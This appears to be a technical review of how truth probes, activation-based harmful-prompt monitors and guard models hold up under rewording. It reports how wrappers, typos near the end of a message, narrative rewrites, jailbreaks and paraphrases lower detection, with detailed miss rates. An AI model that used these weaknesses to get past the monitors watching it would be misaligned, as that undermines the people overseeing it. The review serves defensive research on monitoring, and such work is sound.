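- A non-linear probe, a small neural network, reads the same activation.
- P(True) uses the model's output. After six worked examples, the model chooses between "correct" and "incorrect", and the score is the probability of "correct" divided by the total probability of both.

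One of the four datasets, True-False, consists of short, plain statements on topics such as cities and animals. The other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) supplied questions joined to a right or wrong answer. (The abstract mentions five datasets, but the paper describes four.)

Haller and colleagues altered the text with one to five typos, with stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, with unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), and by translation into French or Spanish. They also negated statements. To measure how far each version had drifted from the text a model was trained on, they used perplexity:

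$$\text{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Here $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $u_i$ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Because OLMo's training text is public, perplexity could be compared with how often phrases appear in that text. Versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer phrases (a correlation of −0.69).

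For each model, dataset and measure, Haller and colleagues fitted a line relating AUC to average perplexity. A negative slope means that separation falls as the text becomes less familiar. These are the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
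| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

All twelve slopes are negative. On True-False, AUC started at 0.96 or higher for all three measures and fell as the text became stranger. Keeping only the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly raised the AUC but left the slope about as steep. Evidently, a model can answer a question correctly in its usual form even when its representation of the answer's truth is fragile.

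The size of the slopes is hard to interpret. The paper calls them standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, and several do. Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slope on True-False (−1.53), but larger models usually assign lower perplexity to text, and the same loss of AUC over a narrower range of perplexity gives a steeper slope.

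The decline was not universal either. Gemma 3 4B had non-linear slopes close to zero or within about one standard error of it on all four datasets. Its linear slopes were exactly 0.00 with no error, probably because the linear probes never learned to separate the statements.

Unfamiliarity also explains only part of the drop in AUC, because translation lowered AUC sharply in Llama 3.1 8B without raising perplexity. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and used the same layer for the altered ones, so some of the information that seemed lost may have been available at another layer.

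None of the alterations was an ordinary paraphrase. Haller and colleagues explain that it is hard to automatically generate rewordings that keep the meaning but differ enough from familiar text. Their results are good evidence about typos, strange syntax and translation, but a fluent rewording might do much less damage.

### Negated statements and added instructions

Negation has received more attention than paraphrase, but it changes a statement's truth value rather than just its wording. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false because the sentence without "not" is true. A probe that fails on such negated statements has learned the wrong concept, but it might still be robust to paraphrase.

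Marks and Tegmark reported in 2024 that truth directions carried over between topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann, however, found that an earlier kind of probe, trained on plain statements, failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation that a small calculation makes clear. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation has one coordinate equal to $t$ and another equal to $t \cdot p$. A probe with weights $a$ and $b$ then gives the score

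$$a\,t + b\,t\,p = t\,(a + b\,p)$$

On plain statements the probe's score is $t(a+b)$, which separates true from false whenever $a+b$ is positive. On negated statements the score is $t(a-b)$, so if $b$ is larger than $a$, the probe labels true statements false and false statements true. Training on plain statements alone cannot reveal this error, because the two coordinates are identical on those statements.

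Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that whether a truth direction holds under negation depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities had an AUC near zero on negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while the general truth direction explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probes transferred well. A developer who takes a truth direction from an early layer may therefore get one that reverses under negation.

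Training also matters. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on example dialogues, using 748 pairs of negated statements from Marks and Tegmark. The table shows the results for two models, converted to AUC.

| | OLMo 2 7B, before | after | Apertus 1.5 8B, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
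| Probe trained on plain statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| The model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Even before fine-tuning, the activations encoded whether the negated statements were true, but at that stage the probe trained on plain statements got the sign wrong. This is consistent with the result from Haller and colleagues, whose activation probes did no worse on negated statements because they were newly trained for them.

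Poulis and colleagues also tested something closer to a format change by comparing bare statements with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions for the two formats were almost perpendicular at some layers, and a probe trained on bare statements sometimes lost much of its accuracy when the question was present. Different wordings of the question, however, gave closely aligned directions. This is some of the best evidence that a truth direction can survive rewording, although it only covers rewording of the instruction.

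The position of a falsehood may matter too. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that end in a lie, but seemed to transfer less easily across a wider range of conversations.

### From a failing probe to failing steering

It is tempting to conclude that if a truth probe fails on reworded text, steering along the same direction will fail too. But detection and steering depend on different quantities. On reworded text, the separation that a probe along $v$ can use is

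$$v \cdot (\mu'_{\text{true}} - \mu'_{\text{false}})$$

where the two $\mu'$ are the average activations of true and false statements in the new wording. The effect of a small push, as for any steering vector, is about $\alpha\, \nabla f(h') \cdot v$, with $h'$ now the reworded prompt's activation and $f$ the strength of the model's preference for a true answer. Rewording can shrink the first quantity without changing the second, or the reverse.

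The inference still has some support. ITI selects heads by probe accuracy and computes its directions from the same activations. If those directions partly represent the phrasing of TruthfulQA, ITI will partly steer the model towards that phrasing. ITI is also supposed to bring out knowledge the model already has. If even a newly trained probe cannot separate true from false, there may be little knowledge to bring out.

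Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this second point in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how much steering changed the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong one. Steering had almost no effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, and the largest effect when it was already confident in the correct one. A rewording that reduces this confidence might therefore also weaken the effect of steering.

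The same experiment also suggests that the direction that detects truth best can be the wrong one to steer along. Ying and colleagues extracted a general direction that detected truth across many kinds of statement, and narrower directions that each worked for one kind and scored near chance on the others. Steering along the general direction lowered the measure by 0.07 on average, while steering along the narrow directions raised it by 0.05. These effects are tiny (an increase of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05).

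Other results also suggest that a direction can separate true from false statements well without steering a model well. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA 7B with the probe's weights, which are fitted to separate true from false, the combined score was 34.8%, compared with 42.3% when they steered with the difference in means. In Laubrock's two models before fine-tuning, the truth direction perfectly separated true from false negated statements, but steering along it changed the answers no more than steering along control directions did. This is weak evidence, because a direction that should have worked also had little effect in those models.

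In all three cases, a good detector steers badly. The inference would fail outright if a poor detector steered well, but there is less evidence of that. The narrow directions from Ying and colleagues come closest to this, since most of them helped despite scoring near chance outside their own kind of statement. However, some came from sets of factual statements, so they may detect truth well on factual questions.

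The size of the push is another reason to doubt that steering fails whenever a probe does. If scores in both classes follow a bell curve, 83% accuracy means their averages are about two standard deviations apart. A rewording that brought the two averages together would make the probe fail, but that shift is small compared with a push of 15 or 20 standard deviations. Whether steering still worked would depend mostly on how the later layers respond to the push.

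The two settings also differ in which text is garbled. Haller and colleagues garbled the whole statement, including the answer. Under ITI, a user may garble the question, but the model writes the answer, normally in fluent prose, and ITI shifts the activations at those answer tokens. The question still affects these activations, but they may be much closer to the ones used to find the directions.

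If a fixed probe fails on reworded text, that is weak evidence that steering will fail. The evidence is somewhat stronger if a newly trained probe fails, because the model may not encode whether a statement is true when it is worded that way.

An experiment on ITI itself could settle the matter. Researchers would choose the heads, directions and strength on TruthfulQA's original questions and then freeze them. They would write several rewordings of a few hundred held-out questions and have people check that each kept its meaning. For each wording, they would measure how well the frozen directions separate true from false reference answers (AUC), and how much ITI raises the rate of written answers that are both truthful and informative. Steering in random directions with the same strength would show how much of that gain comes from any disturbance of that size.

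Probe failure is a useful warning about steering if the gain falls in the same wordings as AUC, but not if the gain holds when AUC collapses. If both fall, the researchers could recompute the directions from the reworded questions. If the gain then recovered, it would mean the old directions were tied to the old phrasing. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be what the model represents under the new wording, or how its later layers respond.

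## Probes that detect harmful prompts from activations

Truth probes are mostly research tools, but developers already use probes to monitor deployed models for harmful requests. These probes need to separate harmful from harmless prompts in whatever form users write them. A probe can fail when the form changes because it learned the style of its harmful training prompts rather than what makes them harmful, or because its score comes from a position in the prompt where the signs of harm are weak.

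### Turning many activations into one score

A prompt of $n$ tokens has $n$ activations at each layer, $h_1$ to $h_n$. A linear probe gives token $j$ the score $s_j = w \cdot h_j + b$ and then combines, or pools, the $n$ scores into one.

Suppose a harmful request of ten tokens sits in the middle of a long harmless text. Suppose also that the probe scores each token of the request 5 and every other token −1, and flags any prompt whose pooled score is above zero.

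| Pooling | Formula | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ | 5 | 5 |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_j s_j$ | 1.13 | −0.97 |

Attention pooling is a weighted average, with weights

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

where $q$ is a second learned vector. Tokens whose activations point along $q$ count for more. In the example, $q \cdot h_j$ is 4 for the request and 0 elsewhere, so each token of the request has about 55 times the weight of an ordinary one. That is enough in a text of 1,000 tokens but not in one of 100,000.

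Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution but produces more false positives as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above zero by chance, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of being flagged, and one of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance.

The example understates how much the last token's activation can represent. Attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens, so this activation can represent the whole prompt, but whether it represents the harm depends on what information the model has carried to the last token.

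### Learning style instead of harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained last-token probes on seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two harmful datasets not used in training, they detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts. Probes on larger models did no better, and the best result for Llama 3.1 70B was 16.7%.

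In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the unfamiliar, harmless prompts in Dolly than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, so a badly placed threshold cannot be the only problem.

Sentence type probably contributed. Both harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that associated questions with harm would miss harmful commands and flag some of Dolly's many questions. But sentence type can't be the whole explanation, because the probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of Dolly's prompts as harmless.

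Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier that counts only words and short phrases. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, it was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The harmful and harmless datasets therefore differ enough in vocabulary that a probe could score well without detecting harm, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary.

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues separated grammar from content by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless versions to remove the original phrasing. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench. The correct label in the last two columns is "harmless".

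| Model | Original prompts | Harmless content, same grammar | Harmless content, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

When the harmless versions kept the original grammar, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful across all the datasets in this experiment. This is the same error as in the two-axis example, where a shared style made a harmless command look harmful. Vocabulary also caused false positives, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts.

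Wang and colleagues did not test paraphrases of harmful prompts that remain harmful. The last column shows that paraphrasing can stop a probe from flagging a prompt, which corrects an error when the content is harmless but would cause one if it were harmful. The poor results on HarmBench suggest that probes would often miss paraphrased harmful prompts.

The failure did not depend much on the kind of probe. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all detected less than half of the AdvBench prompts after training on BeaverTailsEval, and a small neural network also mislabelled most of the harmless versions that kept the original grammar. But three of the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them whether each prompt was safe, so they could evidently identify harm where the probes could not.

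### Reading the wrong position

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on SORRY-Bench requests with and without wrappers, which change the text around a request but not the request itself. The probes copy the design of SafeSwitch, which uses a probe to read the last token of the prompt and activates a refusal mechanism only if the probe flags the prompt.

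| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but the last row shows that these probes already flag too many harmless prompts.

Giving the probe more capacity did not solve the problem. Each probe first compresses the activation to 64 numbers. When Doda increased this to 1,024, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72% to 78% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral and fell from 64% to 56% in OLMo.

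The probes may have missed these requests because they read the wrong directions in activation space. Doda took the average difference between the missed requests and harmless training prompts, and calculated how much of its squared length lay in the 64-dimensional subspace that the probe reads. The share was 2.4% to 3.5%, compared with 9% to 13% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. A random direction in the full 4,096-dimensional space would have a share of about 1.6%, so the probes picked up almost none of what set the missed requests apart.

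Doda then applied the same probes to every token. A program could locate the original request inside the wrapper in 35% to 55% of the missed prompts, depending on the model. In all of these prompts, the probe scored above its threshold at some point within the request but below it at the last token. In Llama, the probe's score peaked at an average of 0.998 within the request and averaged 0.17 at the last token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Doda concludes that the signs of harm that the probe can detect have faded by the last token.

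That conclusion needs a control. When Doda took the maximum score over all tokens, the probes flagged every wrapped request, but also every safe XSTest prompt. Llama's maximum score averaged 0.998 on XSTest, the same as its peak within the harmful requests. The probes were trained only on last-token activations, so their scores on other tokens may mean little. A fairer test would put harmless requests in the same wrappers and check whether they produce lower peaks than harmful ones.

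To use the whole sequence without taking a maximum, Doda built a trajectory model. It works in three steps:

1. Reduce every activation in the user's text to 64 numbers with PCA.
2. Fit two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving between a few unseen states, here two, each of which tends to produce its own kind of activation.
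3. Score a new prompt by how much better the harmful model explains its sequence $z_1, \dots, z_T$:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{P(z_1, \dots, z_T \mid \text{harmful model})}{P(z_1, \dots, z_T \mid \text{harmless model})}$$

The trajectory model caught 90% to 94% of the wrapped requests that the last-token probes had missed, and it flagged only 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. Doda set the model's threshold on plain training prompts, without tuning it to the wrappers.

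Doda nevertheless presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a detector ready for deployment, with good reason. Its false-positive rate is still high for a service with millions of users, and nobody has tested it against attacks designed to evade it. It may also be detecting the wrappers rather than harm, because the wrapped prompts in the test were all harmful and the harmless XSTest prompts were all single sentences. A model that flagged any long, strange prompt would have done just as well. Doda found only weak to moderate correlations between length and score within each group of prompts, but this does not rule out a difference between the groups.

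Typos give cleaner evidence that position matters. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far a typo rotates the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The rotation averaged 43° to 56° at the mistyped token but fell below 15% of that size about ten tokens later. A typo therefore disrupts a last-token probe most when it is near the end of the message. In Llama, changing only the final punctuation mark could rotate the last token's activation by 26°, about three quarters of the typical angle between two unrelated prompts.

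Researchers trained five kinds of probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets and set each to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In one test, they made about three small edits to each message, mostly near the end. In the other, they put a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell.

| Probe | Edits near the end | Typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
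| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum (several heads) | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Replacing the linear last-token probe with a small neural network at the same position gave nearly the same loss, 12.5 points. As in Doda's experiment, a more powerful classifier did not make up for reading only one vulnerable position. Averaging over the whole prompt solved that problem but did worst when the damage was spread throughout the prompt. Typos in every second word are far beyond normal carelessness, and they also affected the model itself. In a small test on Llama, they turned refusals into answers for 20% of the harmful prompts, so the probe and the model's refusal could both fail on the same message.

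David and colleagues found a fix for the last-token probe that takes little compute. They append a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and read the probe at the end of that text, well past any typo. They then discard the added text so that it does not affect the answer. After they retrained the probe at the new position, its loss from edits near the end of the message fell from 12.0 points to 0.6. Retraining the original probe on mistyped examples left a loss of 3.7 points.

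### Why one probe collapses and another does not

Doda also tested the probes on plain requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, and they detected 96% to 100%. On the same datasets, the probes from Wang and colleagues detected at most 43%. Both sets of probes use the last token, and both papers include Llama 3.1 8B. Last-token probes therefore do not always fail on unfamiliar data. The training data most likely explains the difference, since Wang and colleagues found that the choice of layer and classifier mattered little.

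Doda's probes may not have learned to recognise harm, even though they had better training data. Their harmful training prompts probably resembled those in SORRY-Bench, which are commands, like those in HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes may have generalised well partly because the prompts shared this style. They also flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest, which suggests that their threshold was fairly loose.

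David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, provide a useful third comparison. They collected 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and ordinary chat, and repeatedly trained a last-token probe on all but one and tested it on the one left out. For each of the nine datasets with harmful prompts, they measured how well the probe ranked those prompts above a shared pool of harmless ones. AUC ranged from 80% to 99% across three models, which is much better than one would expect from a probe that had learned only style. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench show how much the choice of threshold matters:

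| Paper | Training data | HarmBench caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca and one harmful dataset | 7.5% or 29.0% | 6% or 14% of Dolly |
| Doda | Harmful and harmless prompts from SafeSwitch | At least 96% | 23% of XSTest |
| David and Fomin | Twelve other datasets | 24.2% | 1% of a mixed pool |

The rates in the last column are not directly comparable, because XSTest is designed to cause false positives. Still, the probe trained on twelve datasets caught only a quarter of HarmBench prompts when limited to flagging 1% of harmless ones. Averaged over the nine held-out datasets, it caught 31% in Llama, 30% in Qwen3.5 9B and 18% in Gemma 4 12B. A probe trained on varied data usually ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but a service that cannot tolerate many false positives may still miss most of the harmful prompts in an unfamiliar dataset.

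Since models can often judge harm correctly when asked, a developer could ask the model whether a prompt is harmful before reading the activation. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that adding a task instruction to the prompt improved probes, especially when training data was scarce or the test data was unfamiliar. To test which part of the instruction matters, David and Fomin used the same method of appending temporary text and asked the model to classify the message either as malicious or benign, or as A or B with no explanation of the labels.

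Both versions improved average AUC by similar amounts, about 4 points in Llama, 3 in Gemma and 1 in Qwen. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the meaningful labels raised Llama's detection from 31% to 51%, while the empty labels lowered it by 8 points. The wording of the appended text can therefore make the probe better or worse. An instruction to read the message carefully cut Llama's AUC on one dataset from 83% to 63%. Developers can choose and test this wording in advance, unlike the wording of users' messages.

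### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, then tested them on long prompts filled with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before the code, after it or just before the final repository.

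Ordinary mean and attention pooling failed on these inputs, so Kramár and colleagues designed two alternatives. Both first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$ for each token. The first design, MultiMax, uses several learned vectors $v_1, \dots, v_H$, called heads, and adds up the highest score for each:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

The second design, a rolling attention probe, computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. Text outside a window can't dilute a short harmful passage inside it, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over single tokens.

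The table shows the percentage of attacks that each method missed. The last column shows the percentage of long harmless prompts that each method flagged. The bottom row gives results for a language model that reads the prompt and classifies it.

| Method | Short | Long | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as a narrative | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
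| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 7.8 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

Length alone made the older designs miss attacks, as in the invented example. (The paper says that attention pooling flags too many long prompts, but its results show that it flags too few.) The rolling attention probe reduced the miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 3% without any long training prompts. Training on long prompts also fixed attention pooling, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

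MultiMax caught nearly every long attack but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. Such false positives are the weakness of taking a maximum, although 7.8% is far better than the 100% that Doda got on XSTest. One difference is that Kramár and colleagues trained MultiMax using the maximum, whereas Doda applied the maximum to a probe trained on last tokens.

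Kramár and colleagues made both the jailbreak and narrative sets from the short attacks, so those two columns are especially informative about form. Known jailbreaks raised the mean probe's miss rate from 14% to 70%, but lowered the rolling attention probe's from 9% to 2%. A jailbreak may be easier for a probe to detect than a plain request, perhaps because the added text is itself suspicious. When Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack in a story or scenario, the rolling attention probe's miss rate rose from 9% to 42%. A separate check had confirmed that these narrative prompts still led to harmful answers.

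Better pooling therefore solved the problem of long inputs, but not the problem of explicit requests being recast as narratives. No method was best on every kind of input. The paper's overall error rate hides much of this because it weights a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is reasonable when attacks are rare. The rolling attention probe's overall error rate is only 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

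Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not substantially reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker responds to the defence. The narratives were a mild version of this threat. Each came from a single rewrite, without feedback from the probe, because a more elaborate search had not worked significantly better. An attacker who could see the probe's decisions and keep trying would presumably do better than 42%.

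### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A language model is a better judge of narratives, but running one on every prompt is expensive. A cascade uses it only when the probe is unsure. With probe score $s$ and two thresholds,

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

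Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already found that probes work well as a first stage. Their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also screens with a probe before a more compute-intensive check.

In the Gemini experiments, running the probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received about 8% of prompts, gave a lower overall error than either alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error estimates are very uncertain, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

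A cascade can correct the probe only when the probe's score falls between the thresholds. If a change of form pushes a harmful prompt's score below $\tau_1$, the cascade accepts the prompt without sending it to the language model. Doda makes the same point about SafeSwitch, whose refusal mechanism stays off when the probe misses a request. The missed requests in that study whose position was known had average last-token scores of 0.12 to 0.17, so a cascade that accepted everything below 0.2 would have passed many of them without a second check. Before relying on a cascade, a developer should measure how many reworded harmful prompts score below the lower threshold, because an overall error rate computed mostly from familiar forms won't show this.

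### A newer probe for agent sessions

Reports of production probes have become more common, and Alfano and colleagues list recent ones from OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire. Their Iris Cyber Probe monitors Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, during long tasks that use software tools. The probe updates a running summary at each token instead of pooling at the end, so it can flag a harmful step as it happens and stop flagging once the model refuses.

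A probe's ability to find the harmful part of a session depends heavily on how its training data is labelled. Alfano and colleagues compared labelling each chunk of a session, such as one request or one action, with giving the whole session a single label, using the same network for both. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on chunk labels scored about 0.90 at identifying harmful requests, while those trained on session labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. Session labels worked slightly better for detecting whether a session contained any harm. A probe can therefore be reliable at detecting harmful sessions but poor at identifying which part is harmful.

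The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The gap was much smaller for whole sessions, where the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3, so part of its lead on chunks comes from flagging more readily.

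The same threshold behaved very differently on different kinds of input:

| Source of sessions | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan (a red-teaming company) | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | – | 0.6% |

The Gray Swan false-positive rate is very uncertain, with a standard error of nearly 9 points. These sources also differ in content, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of form. But it shows that a threshold chosen on one mixture of data can give a different false-positive rate on another.

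The Gemini probes had to generalise from short prompts to long ones, while Iris had to generalise from long sessions to short prompts. Iris caught 94.7% of the harmful requests within agent sessions but 78.7% of isolated cybersecurity requests. On the isolated requests, the three language-model classifiers were slightly better than Iris at low false-positive rates. A probe trained only on long sessions may therefore also need short prompts in its training data.

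Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had found against Beam. Counting flagged attacks as blocked reduced the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The agent had no feedback from the probe when it wrote these attacks, so the result measures how well Iris catches attacks aimed only at the model. Iris still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

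## Guard models that read text and agent actions

A guard model reads text instead of the deployed model's activations. In the Gemini experiments, a language model used as a guard missed fewer of the narrative attacks than the probes did, but rewording can also change a guard's classification.

### How a guard produces a score and a label

Most guards start as ordinary language models, which developers fine-tune to classify text. At run time, software places the text $x$ in a template that describes the task and asks for a verdict. The guard then computes a logit for each possible next token. If $z_u$ and $z_s$ are the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", the score is

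$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}$$

and the label is "unsafe" if the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

The score depends only on the difference $z_u - z_s$. If the difference is 3, the score is 0.95, and a rewording has to lower the difference by more than 3 to change the label. If it is 0.2, the score is 0.55, and a stray space might be enough to change the label. The share of labels that change therefore depends on both how many items lie near the threshold and how far a rewording moves them.

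The template may also contain the user's request, earlier turns or documents. The guard processes all of this text together, so text it is not supposed to judge can still shift the score. Telling the guard to judge only the answer does not prevent this, because the instruction is just more text in the template.

### Rewording the answer

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each guard a prompt from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and a model's answer, and reworded only the answer.

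They report the probability that an answer is safe, so a lower score means the answer is rated less safe. In one of their examples, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, on the unsafe side of the threshold.

The table shows the percentage of answers whose label changed under at least one paraphrase. An answer counts as confidently unsafe if its original score was at most 0.25, and as confidently safe if it was at least 0.75.

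| Guard | Confidently unsafe | In between | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

It would be easy to conclude that rewording gets about half of all harmful answers past these guards, but the experiment doesn't show that.

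An answer counts if any of its paraphrases changes the label, so the measure greatly overstates how often one ordinary rewording would change it. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, about 40% of answers would count.

The confidently unsafe group also seems to be very small. Pinneri and Louizos don't report its size, but the smaller Granite model's rate of 35.71% matches 5 out of 14, and the smaller ShieldGemma's 53.12% matches 17 out of 32. Larger multiples would give the same percentages, but a few dozen answers per guard seems likely. For 5 out of 14, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 65%, so the differences between guards mean little. The confidently safe group must be far larger, since a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 answers.

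This imbalance also makes the flip rate harder to interpret. When a guard scores nearly everything as safe, some of the few answers it scores as unsafe will get that score only because of their wording. Rewording them will tend to raise their safety scores, and the resulting flips correct false positives. For instance, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90, though neither sentence is obviously harmful. The flip rate compares a guard with itself and not with a human label, so it cannot separate these corrections from flips that let harmful answers through.

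Some of the paraphrases may not have kept their meaning either. One small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, paraphrased them and decided which paraphrases were faithful. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. The paper's figure of over 90% precision applies to a much stricter setting, which rejected more than nine in ten of the genuine matches. The share may have been higher than 64% in the experiment, because most attempted paraphrases probably keep their meaning, whereas only about a quarter of the pairs in the standard set were true matches. But the filter was loose enough that some flips could be correct responses to a changed meaning.

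The hand-written paraphrases are better controlled. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of 19 rewordings of a polite refusal an average safety score of about 0.96 or higher across prompts, but for 12 of them, the score fell by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt. These guards therefore make large errors because of wording, even on plainly harmless text, but such errors seem rare.

### Training a guard to be consistent

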